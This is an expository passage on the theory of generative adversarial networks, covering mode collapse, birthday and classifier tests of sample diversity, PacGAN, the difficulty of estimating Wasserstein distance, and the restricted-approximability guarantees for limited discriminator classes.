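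ALI's measured diversity was better than its training objective can guarantee. Arora, Risteski and Zhang proved in *Theoretical Limitations of Encoder-Decoder GAN architectures* (2017) that ALI's design does not rule out mode collapse. Its discriminator judges pairs of an image and a code, which are either a real image with the code that an encoder network computes from it, or a generated image with its seed. Suppose that real images contain a little noise, for instance in every hundredth pixel. The encoder can extract this noise and use it as the code. The generator can keep a finite list of images, use the seed to choose one, and write the seed into the noisy pixels. Either way, the discriminator receives a realistic image paired with the noise inside it. By an argument like the one for ordinary GANs, a long enough list fools every discriminator with a given number of parameters. For a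 fixed advantage, the length required grows in proportion to that number, up to logarithmic factors. The codes are then meaningless, and most of the target is missing. The same three researchers published this theorem with the birthday test in *Do GANs learn the distribution?* (2018).

### Training a classifier on generated images

The birthday test needs human judges. Santurkar, Schmidt and Madry (2017), in *A Classification-Based Study of Covariate Shift in GAN Distributions*, replaced them with classifiers and examined five GANs, including DCGAN, ALI and the Wasserstein GAN. They trained each GAN on data with equal numbers of images from several classes, then used a classifier to count how often each class appeared in the output. All five GANs produced some classes more often than others, and the imbalance did not shrink with further training. In a task with five kinds of scene, some kinds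 were almost absent.

They then tested whether generated images could replace real ones as training data. They trained one GAN on photographs of smiling people and another on photographs of people who were not smiling, then used both to generate a labelled set as large as the real one. If both GANs had matched their targets, a classifier trained on this set should do about as well on real photographs as one trained on real data. A 32-layer network reached 92.4% accuracy when trained on all 156,160 real photographs, but between 55.8% and 65.3% when trained on generated ones, depending on the GAN. The same architecture reached 71.2% when trained on only about 150 real photographs. A linear classifier lost less accuracy, scoring between 69.5% and 83.4% with generated images compared with 85.6% with real ones, and using ten times as many generated images made almost no difference.

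Poor image quality does not seem to explain the gap for faces, because a classifier trained on real photographs agreed with the intended label for 93% to 98% of generated faces. Santurkar and colleagues blame low diversity, especially among examples near the edge of the distribution. But one GAN made all the smiling faces and another made all the rest, so a classifier trained on their images could have learned to tell the two GANs apart by their quirks, which would be useless on real faces. The results are strong evidence that the GANs missed their targets, but weaker evidence that low diversity was the reason.

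Experiments with known targets avoid some of this ambiguity. Santurkar and colleagues trained a simple GAN on a 75-dimensional normal distribution with equal variance in every direction, and its output varied much less in some directions than in others. The GAN lost variety even though the target had no separate clusters to drop. *Evaluating the distribution learning capabilities of GANs* (2019) reports that GANs mostly failed to reproduce sets of points with gaps or with noisy, sharp bends. When trained on pictures of polygons, they did not seem to learn how many objects of one kind a picture should contain.

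All of this evidence comes from GANs built in the field's first five years, and most of them made small images. The evidence does not show how varied the output of later, much larger generators is.

### Why a batch reveals more than a single sample

The birthday test can detect duplicates that a discriminator misses because the test compares many samples with each other, while an ordinary discriminator classifies one sample at a time.

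The earlier generator picks from 11.1 million random strings, and the best discriminator in its class had an accuracy of at most 52.5% against it. A batch of 3,900 of the generator's outputs contains a repeat about half the time, while a batch of real strings practically never does. The rule "generated if any string repeats" therefore has an accuracy of about 75% on batches, without any trained weights. The single-sample discriminators failed because they were too small to store the generator's list. A discriminator that sees a whole batch doesn't need the list, because it can compare the strings with each other.

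If no discriminator in a class has an advantage above ε on a single sample, then a discriminator that judges k samples together has an advantage of at most kε, provided that the class contains every function that results from fixing all but one of its inputs. Suppose we replace the k real samples in a batch with generated ones, one at a time. At each step the other k − 1 samples stay fixed, so the batch discriminator is a function of the one sample that changes, and its average output moves by at most ε, or at most kε after all k replacements. The duplicate check in the example violates this condition, because with 3,899 strings fixed it becomes a lookup of 3,899 stored strings, and a discriminator in the class could store only 80.

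For unrestricted discriminators, Lin, Khetan and colleagues (2017), in *PacGAN*, give the exact ceiling. If the total variation distance is τ, the largest possible advantage on k samples is

1 − (1 − τ)^k ≤ kτ.

This ceiling holds because real and generated samples can be drawn in coordination so that each pair agrees with probability 1 − τ, and all k pairs agree with probability (1 − τ)^k. A generator that omits a region holding 2% of the target reaches the ceiling. The best possible accuracy on single samples is 51%. A batch of 50 real samples has a 64% chance of including at least one from the missing region, and a generated batch never includes one, so the best possible accuracy on batches of 50 is 82%.

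Other errors become easier to detect more slowly as the discriminator sees more samples at once. Lin and colleagues compare two generators whose target is the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. One never produces values below 0.2. The other covers the whole range but produces values below 0.5 only 30% of the time, instead of 50%. Both have a total variation distance of 0.2 from the target, so an ideal discriminator is 60% accurate against either from one sample. From four samples, it is 80% accurate against the generator with the gap and 67% accurate against the other. A GAN whose discriminator sees batches therefore penalises missing regions more heavily than a mild imbalance.

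PacGAN applies this by giving the discriminator several samples at once, all real or all generated, stacked like extra colour channels so that only the first layer grows. Lin and colleagues tested it on images of three random handwritten digits, which can form 1,000 combinations. An ordinary DCGAN produced 79 of them on average. With two samples per decision, the same GAN produced all 1,000 in each of ten runs. Even with four samples, the discriminator had only 0.3% more parameters than the original, so extra capacity can hardly explain the gain. An older method, minibatch discrimination, also compares samples within a batch, but it produced only about 25 combinations with eleven times as many parameters, so a discriminator that sees a batch does not always learn to use it well.

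### Too weak a discriminator, or too little optimisation?

These GANs may have lost variety because no discriminator in the class could detect that it was missing. It is also possible that some discriminators in the class could detect this, but training did not find them or did not move the generator far enough in response. Bai and colleagues conjecture that poor optimisation is the cause. If they are right, a larger discriminator may not help much.

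The main evidence for limited capacity is Arora and Zhang's finding that variety grew with the size of the discriminator. They ran the birthday test on DCGANs with discriminators of eight sizes and kept the other settings fixed. They called this a crude first test.

Lin and colleagues repeated the birthday test on CelebA with four of those sizes and did not see the same pattern. The share of 1,024-image batches with a duplicate was 100%, 42%, 86% and 65%, from the smallest discriminator to the largest. They examined only 20 batches per size, so each figure is uncertain by roughly ten percentage points, which is too little to explain the lack of a steady improvement. On a simpler target, a grid of 25 clusters, a tenfold change in the number of parameters had little effect on how many clusters the generators found.

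Capacity did matter a great deal for very small discriminators. The table shows how many of the 1,000 digit combinations GANs produced, on average, when the discriminator was a quarter or half the size of the generator. Unrolling is a training method in which each generator update accounts for how the discriminator would respond over its next few steps.

| GAN | Quarter size | Half size |
|---|---|---|
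| DCGAN, in the original study of unrolling | 31 | 628 |
| The same study, unrolled 10 steps | 327 | 817 |
| DCGAN, as run by Lin and colleagues | 79 | 488 |
| PacGAN, 2 samples | 485 | 841 |
| PacGAN, 4 samples | 667 | 820 |

Doubling the relative size of the discriminator raised the DCGAN's variety sixfold in one study and twentyfold in the other. But unrolling raised it tenfold without changing the discriminator's size, so even the smallest discriminators could have improved the generator much more than they did in ordinary training. These networks had at most a few thousand weights, so the effect of size may not hold for larger ones.

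An experiment by Li, Madry, Peebles and Schmidt, described in lecture notes by Aiylam and colleagues, separates the two explanations more cleanly. The target was an equal mixture of two normal distributions, and the generator only had to learn their means. Each discriminator marked two intervals of the line as real. When the researchers computed the best discriminator before every generator update, the generator always converged to the target. When they trained both sides with ordinary gradient steps, the generator failed more often than not. Sometimes both means moved to the same place, and sometimes the gradients vanished and the generator stopped at a wrong value. One cause was that the discriminator could improve its score by shrinking an interval where generated samples outnumbered real ones, until the interval disappeared and the discriminator was less able to tell the distributions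 apart. Both procedures used the same discriminator class, so the difference in results came from optimisation alone.

Bai and colleagues note that a well-trained discriminator can often separate an image GAN's output from real data, as Arjovsky and Bottou found with DCGAN. This shows that training had not made the neural net distance small. But a new discriminator may succeed by spotting a texture that no real photograph has, and its success is then little evidence that it would notice if a GAN with flawless images never produced certain faces.

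Gulrajani, Raffel and Metz avoided this difficulty by testing a "model" that only replayed its training set, so all its images were real. Their critic still detected the lack of variety, which shows that a network of ordinary size can detect when a list of real images is too short. The theorem about limited discriminators also doesn't imply that the observed losses of variety were unavoidable. For a discriminator with a million 8-bit weights, it guarantees an advantage below 0.05 only for lists of about 1.1 billion images, thousands of times more than the 160,000 faces estimated for DCGAN. Optimisation therefore seems the more likely explanation for most of these GANs, and capacity seems to be a serious constraint mainly for the smallest discriminators.

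## Why not use the most powerful discriminator class?

Enlarging the discriminator class can make missing variety detectable, but the distances defined by the most powerful classes can't be computed exactly for real data. The largest advantage is the total variation distance if the class contains every function, and W1 if it contains every 1-Lipschitz function. A small value of either distance would mean that p and q are close, but estimates from samples can be large for a perfect generator and close to zero for one that has memorised its training set.

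### What a sample hides

Arora and colleagues prove this for a simple target, a normal distribution in d dimensions with mean 0 and variance 1/d in each coordinate. When d is large, almost every draw lies at a distance of about 1 from the origin. The empirical distribution of m draws gives each draw probability 1/m. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the target and this empirical distribution is log 2, its maximum, however large m is. W1 is at least 1.1 unless m is exponential in d.

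The Jensen–Shannon divergence is at its maximum because a continuous target gives probability zero to any finite list of points, so checking whether a draw is on the list separates the two distributions perfectly. The bound on W1 follows from the distance between independent draws, which in high dimensions are almost perpendicular and therefore about √2 (1.41) apart. The probability that a new draw lands within 1.2 of a given sample point falls exponentially with d, and in 1,000 dimensions it is below 3 × 10^−11. Even with a million sample points, at least 99.997% of the target's mass must therefore move more than 1.2 to reach any of them.

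A generator that always outputs the origin has a W1 distance of only about 1 from the target, so by this measure a single point at the target's centre is a better approximation than a million genuine samples.

Suppose the generator is perfect, so that q = p and the true W1 is 0. If we draw m real and m generated samples, hardly any real sample has a generated one nearby, and the W1 between the two sets is again at least 1.1. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between them is log 2. Adding a little Gaussian noise to give both sets a density barely lowers this divergence.

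Conversely, suppose a generator outputs random examples from its training set. A large enough sample of its output is almost identical to the training set, so the empirical W1 is close to 0 even though the true W1 is above 1.

The neural net distance can also miss this memorisation, but it can be estimated reliably from samples. The true W1 misses much less, but its estimate can be too high or too low.

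### How many samples would be enough?

As the number of samples grows, the empirical W1 does converge to the true one. *On the rate of convergence in Wasserstein distance of the empirical measure* (2013) bounds the error for finite samples in every dimension. For bounded data in d > 2 dimensions, the error shrinks at worst like n^(−1/d). If n points are spread evenly over a unit cube, each has a volume of 1/n to itself. That is the volume of a small cube with sides of length n^(−1/d), so a typical draw from the target is about that far from the nearest point. Halving this distance takes 2^d times as many points.

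| Dimension d | Samples needed to halve the error | Samples needed to cut it to a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 times as many | 100 times as many |
| 10 | 1,024 times | 10 billion times |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10^30 times | 10^100 times |

(In two dimensions, a logarithmic factor raises the numbers slightly.)

The average of one fixed function is much easier to estimate than W1, because its error shrinks like n^(−1/2) in any dimension. *Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)* (Stanczuk et al., 2021) points out that W1 would be just as easy to estimate if someone supplied the best 1-Lipschitz function. Finding that function from the samples is hard because the 1-Lipschitz class is rich enough to fit their random variation.

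If the data lie near a low-dimensional surface, the convergence rate depends on the dimension of that surface, which can be much smaller than the number of pixels. *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures* (2017) also shows that the rate for a single distribution can change radically as n grows. A distribution made of a few tight clusters, for example, behaves like a few points until n is large enough for the spread within each cluster to matter.

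Even so, estimating the distance accurately for images would take far too many samples. Stanczuk and colleagues cite estimates that CIFAR-10 and CelebA have an intrinsic dimension of around 20, at which halving the error takes about a million times as many samples. They drew pairs of samples from the same 20-dimensional normal distribution, with up to 10,000 points each, and extrapolated the trend. Although the true distance is 0, bringing the estimate down to 0.1 would take more than 10^20 samples, and bringing it down to 0.01 would take more than 10^40. This is a long extrapolation, but it agrees with the theoretical rate.

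Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2017) note in *On the Discrimination-Generalization Trade-off in GANs* that the total variation distance between a uniform target and its own empirical distribution is always at its maximum, no matter how many samples are drawn.

### A perfect discriminator gives no useful gradient

Even with unlimited samples, an unrestricted discriminator can be bad for training. A GAN's generator improves by following the discriminator's gradient, which is how the score changes when a generated sample changes slightly. Arjovsky and Bottou proved that when real and generated samples lie on two thin surfaces, the perfect discriminator can have a constant value of 1 around almost every real sample and 0 around almost every generated one. A small change to a generated sample then leaves its score at 0, so the gradient is zero.

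They also bounded the gradient for a discriminator D that is only close to perfect. Suppose that D's values and slopes together differ from the perfect discriminator's by less than ε, and let M bound how strongly the generator's output responds to its weights. The generator is trying to lower the average of log(1 − D). By the chain rule, the gradient for one sample is at most the slope of D, times the generator's response, divided by 1 − D. On generated samples the slope is below ε and 1 − D is above 1 − ε, so the average gradient is smaller than

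M ε / (1 − ε).

As the discriminator approaches perfection, the generator's gradient goes to zero. In Arjovsky and Bottou's DCGAN experiment, the gradient shrank by up to five orders of magnitude within 4,000 steps of training a new discriminator.

A common workaround is to have the generator raise the average of log D instead. Arjovsky and Bottou showed that, if p and q have densities and the discriminator is optimal, each step then follows the gradient that lowers

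KL(q‖p) − 2 JS(p, q).

The Jensen–Shannon term has the wrong sign, so it pushes the distributions apart. The other term, KL(q‖p), penalises the generator heavily for implausible samples but very little for missing parts of the target. Arjovsky and Bottou think this explains why GANs make good-looking samples but drop modes. The gradient no longer has to vanish, but it becomes very unstable when the discriminator is a noisy approximation to the optimum.

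### Limiting the slope

Limiting the discriminator's steepness removes the flat regions. In the earlier example, two parallel line segments are a distance θ apart, with the generated one on the right. An unrestricted discriminator can drop from 1 to 0 anywhere in the gap and be flat elsewhere. A 1-Lipschitz function can change by at most θ across the gap, and minus the horizontal coordinate achieves this. Its slope has magnitude 1 everywhere, including on the generated segment, and following its gradient moves that segment towards the real one.

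Arjovsky and colleagues proved a general version of this in *Wasserstein GAN*. For a feedforward generator with an ordinary random seed, W1 changes continuously with the weights and has a gradient almost everywhere. To compute the gradient, one can hold the best 1-Lipschitz function fixed and differentiate its average over generated samples. So, in theory, training the discriminator to its optimum no longer destroys the gradient.

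Enforcing the limit on a neural network is harder. Arjovsky and colleagues kept every weight between −0.01 and 0.01, which they called "a clearly terrible way to enforce a Lipschitz constraint". Too wide a range makes the discriminator slow to train, and too narrow a range can make gradients vanish in deep networks. A later version, WGAN-GP, instead penalises the discriminator when its slope at points between real and generated samples differs from 1.

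### Better estimates of W1, worse images

WGAN-GP does not come close to computing W1 either. Stanczuk and colleagues calculated that the exact W1 between two fixed sets of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images was 41.21. They then trained WGAN-GP discriminators on the same two sets for 300,000 steps. After correcting for the steepest slope, they got estimates that were about ten times too small. This task was easier than GAN training, in which the generator keeps changing.

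A more accurate estimate of W1 does not always produce a better generator. Stanczuk and colleagues compared WGAN-GP on CelebA with the c-transform, a training method that closely tracks the W1 between batches of real and generated images. The c-transform produced blurry faces, while those from WGAN-GP looked realistic.

To find out why, they compared three fixed batches with random batches of real faces. A batch that repeated the average face had a mean W1 distance of 47.91 from the random batches. A batch of cluster centres, chosen to minimise the total distance from each image to its nearest centre, had a mean distance of 39.44. A batch of real faces had a higher mean distance than both. A perfect generator would therefore have a higher loss than one that produced the same blurred face every time.

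The earlier normal distribution has the same geometry, with independent draws 1.41 apart but only 1 from the centre. In simulations with a standard normal target, the mean scored better than a new random sample once the dimension exceeded 15. Stanczuk and colleagues also proved that no distribution on k points has a smaller W1 distance from the data than one placed on the best k cluster centres.

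A biased coin shows the same effect without any high-dimensional geometry. Let the target be 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise, and compare the generator with one real toss at a time. If the generator produces a 1 with probability θ, the average W1 is

0.3(1 − θ) + 0.7θ = 0.3 + 0.4θ.

The correct generator, with θ = 0.3, scores 0.42. A generator that never produces a 1 scores 0.30, so minimising the batch distance removes the rarer outcome.

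Small batches may not fully explain the blurry faces. Stanczuk and colleagues also tried the Sinkhorn divergence, a smoothed relative of W1. In 20 dimensions, its estimate was already close to zero for two samples of 500 points from the same distribution, but models trained with it still produced blurry faces. They conjecture that the pixel-by-pixel distance causes the blur, because it can place a slightly altered photograph further from the original than an unrelated photograph. Their experiments are good evidence against minimising W1 on raw pixels, though they do not fully separate the two causes.

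In a low-dimensional task, limiting the discriminator's slope also improved the original GAN, whose loss has no theoretical connection to W1. This supports Stanczuk and colleagues' view that the limit itself helps training, whether or not the loss approximates W1.

### What a limited class can enforce

If the discriminators are limited in practice, the generator only has to produce a distribution that they cannot tell apart from the target. Liu, Bousquet and Chaudhuri (2017), in *Approximation and Convergence Properties of Generative Adversarial Learning*, describe the result as moment matching, which means that the generator has to match the target's averages of certain functions and the loss depends on nothing else about the target.

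For the original GAN, suppose that log D has the same average under p and q for every D in the class. We can then replace the average over real samples in V by one over generated samples:

V(D) = average of log[D(1 − D)] over generated samples.

The product D(1 − D) is largest at D = 1/2, where V = −2 log 2. If the class contains the constant 1/2, no discriminator in it can do better than that constant, however different p and q are in other respects.

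Suppose the discriminator's score is a weighted sum of x, x² and a constant. A uniform distribution between −√3 and √3 has mean 0 and variance 1, and so does a fair coin that lands on −1 or 1, so every discriminator of this form gives them the same average score. Liu and colleagues proved that for scores built from a fixed list of features like this, the best generators are exactly those that match the target's average for every feature. This is true for a family of losses derived from different divergences, including KL, so the choice of divergence affects training but doesn't change which generators are optimal.

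A neural network's last layer also takes a weighted sum of the features that earlier layers compute. Liu and colleagues showed that, for networks with smooth activations and a suitable loss, an optimal generator must match the target distribution on the average output of every network in the class.

### Detecting every difference with a small class

Matching all these averages may still force q to equal p, even if the class is small. Zhang and colleagues proved that it does whenever the class's linear span, the set of all weighted sums of its members and a constant, is dense in the bounded continuous functions, meaning that some weighted sum comes as close as we like to any such function. If every member of the class has the same average under p and q, then so does every weighted sum, and therefore so does every bounded continuous function, which is possible only if p and q are identical.

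Single neurons, max(w·x + b, 0), are enough to tell apart any two different distributions on a bounded region. This is because weighted sums of them are networks with one hidden layer, which can approximate every continuous function there if they are wide enough. For example, linear discriminators cannot distinguish an equal mixture of −1 and 1 from a point mass at 0, but the neuron max(x, 0) can, since its average is 1/2 on the first and 0 on the second.

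A small class also makes the distance easier to estimate. Zhang and colleagues' bound on the sampling error depends on how well functions in the class can fit random labels on m samples. The class of all bounded functions can fit any labels, so the bound does not shrink as m grows. The table compares several classes for bounded data. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) uses functions built from a kernel, a fixed measure of similarity between two samples.

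| Discriminator class | Distance | Detects every difference? | Sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All functions with values from 0 to 1 | Total variation | Yes | Need not shrink |
| All 1-Lipschitz functions | W1 | Yes | m^(−1/d) for d above 2 |
| Kernel functions of bounded size | MMD | Yes, for suitable kernels | m^(−1/2) |
| Single neurons with bounded weights | Neural net distance | Yes | m^(−1/2) |
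| Straight lines with bounded slope | Scaled difference in means | No | m^(−1/2) |

Single neurons can detect any difference between two distributions without needing many samples, but the difference they measure can be tiny. They can barely distinguish the real distribution from a generator that reproduces a long list of real samples. The density of their span guarantees only that the measured distance between different distributions is not exactly zero.

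### Why density gives no usable rate

To turn a small neural net distance into a bound on W1, we need to control the averages of functions outside the class. If a function g is a weighted sum of neurons, the gap between its averages under p and q is at most the sum of the absolute weights times the neural net distance. If g is only within e of such a sum, the bound grows by 2e. Closer approximations usually need larger weights, and the density condition doesn't limit how large they can be.

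For example, let p be uniform between 0 and 1, and let q have density 1 + cos(2πnx), which adds n ripples. W1 is 1/(π²n), but the largest advantage of any neuron with slope at most 1 is 1/(2π²n²). With 1,000 ripples, W1 is about 0.0001 and the neuron's advantage is about 0.00000005. W1 is 2n times the neuron's advantage, so no fixed multiple of the neural net distance can bound W1.

Zhang and colleagues derived a general bound for single neurons on data in a ball of radius 1. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, W1 is at most

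(neural net distance)^(2/(d+3)).

In one dimension the exponent is 1/2, which matches the relation between the two distances in the ripple example. In 100 dimensions it is 2/103. Ignoring the constants, guaranteeing a W1 below 0.1 would require a neural net distance of about 10^−51. With a small class, estimating that distance from m samples leaves an error of about m^(−1/2) in any dimension, but the resulting bound on W1 shrinks only like m^(−1/(d+3)), which is slightly worse than estimating W1 directly.

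A larger discriminator can still be better, even though a single neuron can in principle detect every difference. With more functions to choose from, a weighted sum needs smaller weights to represent the same g, so the same neural net distance gives a tighter bound.

Bounding KL is harder still. Zhang and colleagues can bound it only when the logarithm of p/q is close to a weighted sum of discriminators with moderate weights. If images lie on thin surfaces, p/q may not exist, and KL can be infinite while the neural net distance is tiny. They suggest this could explain experiments in which a GAN's loss improved while its likelihood on test data got worse.

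These bounds have to cover every pair of distributions, including pairs that no generator in use could produce. But a discriminator class matched to a particular generator family has far fewer differences to detect.

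## When does a restricted discriminator class guarantee closeness?

A small discriminator class can guarantee closeness if the generator can only produce distributions that the class separates well. In the earlier example, the generator fooled every network of a given size by picking from a fixed list of real samples. A generator that can produce only normal distributions can't do this, because a normal distribution isn't confined to a finite list of points. The discriminators then only have to distinguish one normal distribution from another.

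Bai and colleagues call this property restricted approximability. Let G be the family of distributions that the generator can produce, F the discriminator class, and W_F the integral probability metric for F. In its main form, the property holds if every q in G satisfies

c · W1(p, q)^α ≤ W_F(p, q) ≤ C · W1(p, q),

where c and C are positive constants and α is between 1 and 2. The upper bound is easy, because it holds for all distributions if every discriminator in F is C-Lipschitz. The lower bound is the difficult part, and it is the one that fails when G contains long lists of real samples.

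The lower bound means that a small W_F can rule out mode collapse. Suppose 10% of the target lies in a cluster, and the generator produces nothing within a distance of 10 of it. That mass must move a distance of at least 10, so W1 is at least 0.1 × 10 = 1 and, by the lower bound, W_F is at least c. If W_F is smaller than c, the generator can't have missed the cluster in this way.

Because F is small, W_F can also be estimated from samples. Bai and colleagues show that the true W_F differs from its value on n real and n generated samples by, on average, at most four times the Rademacher complexity of F. This complexity measures how well the members of F can fit random labels on n points. A small measured W_F then implies a small true W_F, which implies a small true W1. This avoids estimating W1 directly, which would take far too many samples in high dimensions.

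*2-Wasserstein Approximation via Restricted Convex Potentials* (2019) starts instead from the discriminator class and notes that, for any given class, there is some set of distributions on which its distance is accurate. This helps in practice if that set contains the target and every distribution the generator might produce.

### Normal distributions

Take all normal distributions in d dimensions whose means have length at most M and whose standard deviations lie between σ_min and σ_max in every direction. Let the discriminators be single ReLU units, max(v·x + b, 0), where v has length at most 1 and b is between −M and M. Bai and colleagues proved that, up to a constant factor in the lower bound,

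(1/√d) · (σ_min/σ_max) · W1 ≤ W_F ≤ W1.

The proof treats means and spreads separately. A linear function can measure the whole gap between two means, and any linear function is the difference of two ReLU units, since t = max(t, 0) − max(−t, 0). So at least one of the two units detects at least half the gap. For the spreads, suppose both means are zero. A unit with b = 0 has an average output of s/√(2π) on a normal distribution with standard deviation s along v, so it detects about 40% of any difference in standard deviation along that direction.

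The factor 1/√d is unavoidable with these discriminators because each unit depends on x only through one projection, v·x. For example, if a standard normal distribution in 1,000 dimensions is stretched by 10%, the standard deviation along any single direction changes from 1 to 1.1, and the best ReLU unit has a gap of 0.04. Replacing the ReLU with another 1-Lipschitz function of one projection could at most double this gap. But the small differences in 1,000 directions add up. A typical sample lies 31.6 from the origin under the first distribution and 34.8 under the second, and W1 is about 3.2, roughly 80 times the ReLU unit's gap. A discriminator that computes the length of x would have a gap equal to the full W1 distance, because it combines all the directions.

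Even with this loss, the guarantee requires far fewer samples than estimating W1 directly. If σ_min and σ_max are similar and M is not too large, the error in W1 shrinks like d/√n, so cutting the error to a tenth takes 100 times as many samples in any dimension. Learning a normal distribution doesn't require a GAN, however, because its mean and covariance are easy to compute from the data.

### Exponential families

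Many standard families of distributions have densities of the form

p_θ(x) = exp(θ·T(x)) / Z(θ),

where θ is a list of parameters, Z(θ) makes the total probability 1, and T(x) is a list of features known as sufficient statistics. For normal distributions on the line, T(x) consists of x and x². Bai and colleagues used weighted sums of these features as discriminators, with a weight vector of length at most 1. W_F is then the distance between the two lists of average features.

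Discriminators built from x and x² can distinguish any two different normal distributions, because the mean and variance determine a normal distribution. They miss some differences between other distributions.

How well they separate a pair depends on the curvature of log Z. Suppose that this curvature is between γ and β in every direction, and that two members of the family have parameters a distance r apart. Their average features then differ by at least γr, and the KL divergence between them is at most βr²/2. Eliminating r gives

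KL ≤ β W_F² / (2γ²).

If the data lie in a set of diameter D, the inequalities W1 ≤ D × TV and 2 TV² ≤ KL turn this into

W1 ≤ D√β / (2γ) × W_F.

The guarantee becomes weak when γ is small, because the parameters can then change a lot while the average features hardly move.

### Invertible networks

For neural network generators, Bai and colleagues built discriminators that can compute log p − log q for any two distributions in the family. They began with generators that turn d normally distributed random numbers into d outputs through ℓ layers. Every weight matrix is square and invertible, and the activation function is smooth and strictly increasing, like a smoothed leaky ReLU. Another network can then compute log p(x) in three steps:

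1. It runs the generator backwards to recover the seed z from x. Each layer undoes one layer of the generator, using the inverse activation and the inverse weight matrix, so this takes ℓ layers.
2. It computes the log-density of the seed. For a normal seed with standard deviations γ₁, …, γ_d, this is a constant minus the sum of z_i²/(2γ_i²), which takes one more layer that squares its inputs.
3. It corrects for stretching, because density falls wherever the generator spreads seeds apart. The correction is the log-determinant of the derivative of the backward map. That derivative is a product of inverse weight matrices and diagonal matrices of activation slopes. The weight matrices contribute a constant that doesn't depend on x. The slopes contribute a sum over values that the backward network has already computed.

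The resulting network has at most ℓ + 1 layers and about ℓd² parameters. Subtracting two such networks gives a network that computes log p − log q with at most ℓ + 2 layers.

For example, let z be a single standard normal number, and let the generator halve negative values and leave positive ones alone. The backward map doubles negative values. Up to a shared constant, log p(x) is −x²/2 for positive x and −(2x)²/2 + log 2 for negative x, where the log 2 corrects for the squeezing. (This activation has a kink at zero, which the theorem's smoothness condition rules out, but the calculation is the same.)

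A discriminator that outputs log p − log q has an average of KL(p‖q) on p and −KL(q‖p) on q. The gap between the averages is the sum of the two divergences, so

KL(p‖q) + KL(q‖p) ≤ W_F(p, q).

Zhang and colleagues' earlier bound on KL required log(p/q) to be close to a weighted sum of discriminators. Here the discriminator class is designed so that it contains log(p/q) itself.

The last step goes from KL to W1. If the generator stretches distances by at most a factor L, every 1-Lipschitz function of its output has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation L. A theorem by Bobkov and Götze then gives W1² ≤ 2L² KL(p‖q), and the same holds with p and q exchanged. Adding the two inequalities yields

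W1(p, q) ≤ L √W_F(p, q).

Such networks can produce exponentially many modes, and if W_F is small enough, the generator must cover most of them. The same argument applies to mixtures of k normal distributions with identity covariance and centres within distance M of the origin, for which W1² ≤ (M² + 1) W_F.

The constants can be very large, though. If each weight matrix stretches distances by up to 2, a ten-layer generator can have L = 1,024. Guaranteeing a W1 below 0.1 then takes a W_F below about 10^−8. The sampling error of W_F is of order

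√(d⁴ log n / (δ⁴ n)),

where δ is the smallest standard deviation in the seed. With d = 100 and δ = 1, bringing this down to 10^−8 would take more than 10^25 samples, ignoring constants. Even a generator with L = 1 would need about 3 × 10^13. These are worst-case bounds, and training may need far less data, but a number of samples that is polynomial in the dimension can still be out of reach.

### Generators that produce thin surfaces

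When a generator's output lies on a thin surface, KL is usually infinite and the argument above fails. Bai and colleagues extended it to injective generators, which never map two seeds to the same output, by adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation β to both distributions. The noisy versions, p^β and q^β, have densities, and for small β the noise barely changes W1.

A network can approximate log p^β(x) by finding a seed that could have produced x and then estimating how much probability comes from the seeds around it. Less noise means less distortion but steeper discriminators, with slopes of up to order 1/β⁴. Bai and colleagues therefore included β in the definition of the distance, which is the smallest value over all β of

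[W_F(p^β, q^β) + β log(1/β)]^(1/2).

Up to constants, W1 is at most this smoothed distance, so a small value still rules out severe mode collapse. The reverse bound is much weaker, because the smoothed distance is at most W1^(1/6) times a polynomial in d, plus an exponentially small term. Even ignoring the polynomial, a generator with a W1 of one millionth could have a smoothed distance of 0.1, so a fairly large value is poor evidence that the generator has failed.

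The exponent 1/6 may be too optimistic. With slopes of order 1/β⁴, the best β balances W1/β⁴ against β, and taking the square root gives an exponent of 1/10. A smaller exponent does not affect the protection against mode collapse.

### The synthetic experiments

In Bai and colleagues' circle and spiral experiments, W1 and the neural net distance fell together. The generator and the discriminator each had two hidden layers of 50 ReLU units, and the discriminator took ten steps for every generator step. The researchers computed W1 from fresh samples, which is reliable in two dimensions.

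By iteration 10,000, the generated points lay very close to the target curves. Bai and colleagues plot the agreement but do not report a correlation coefficient. Their theorems do not cover these ordinary ReLU networks, so the result suggests that restricted approximability holds more widely. But both targets were easy and the generators learned them well, so the experiment does not show how the neural net distance would have behaved if a generator had produced only a few distinct points.

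A second set of experiments followed the theory more closely. The target was the output of a random two-layer invertible network in ten dimensions, and the generator had the same architecture, so the target was guaranteed to be in the generator's family. Both densities were explicit, so KL could be computed. It started between 10 and 30 and fell below 1 in the best run. The distance measured by newly trained discriminators tracked KL closely, both within each run and across runs, and was a much better guide than the training loss. Ordinary fully connected discriminators also produced good generators, although the distance they measured tracked KL less well across runs.

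They then tested the distance separately from the effects of GAN training by comparing pairs of generators whose weights differed only by small random changes. The correlation between the logarithms of KL and the neural net distance was 0.73 for the specially designed discriminators and 0.75 for ordinary ones. The special design made little difference in this test, which is encouraging because practitioners generally use ordinary discriminators.

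Bai and colleagues take the low KL as strong evidence that mode collapse did not occur, but a KL below 1 still allows a serious imbalance. If a generator puts only 10% of its output in a region that holds half of the target's probability mass, and is otherwise perfect, KL(p‖q) is 0.51.

### Which assumptions can be checked?

Some restriction on the generator is necessary, because unrestricted networks can probably compute pseudorandom functions that no efficient discriminator detects. However, it is hard to confirm that a real model satisfies the particular restrictions in these theorems.

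Bai and colleagues mostly assume that the target belongs to the generator family. Nobody can verify this for photographs from samples, and there is some evidence against it for invertible networks. An earlier study, Flow-GAN, trained invertible generators as GANs on real images and found that KL became extremely large. Under Bai and colleagues' theory, KL should be small when training succeeds, so they infer that invertible networks cannot generate the real data. Alternatively, the training may not have made W_F small.

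The theory can still apply when the target is slightly outside the generator family. Liang (2018), in *How Well Generative Adversarial Networks Learn Distributions*, bounded the expected squared total variation distance by the sum of three terms: the discriminators' error in approximating log(p/q), the generator family's distance from the target, and the sampling error. The bound on the discriminators' error must hold even for the worst generator in the family, because training might produce that generator.

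Even a small mismatch can weaken this bound considerably. Suppose the best generator's density is within 10% of the target's everywhere, and the discriminators' outputs lie between −1 and 1. With perfect discriminators and unlimited data, the bound on the total variation distance is still about 0.23, which would allow an ideal classifier to distinguish the two distributions with 62% accuracy.

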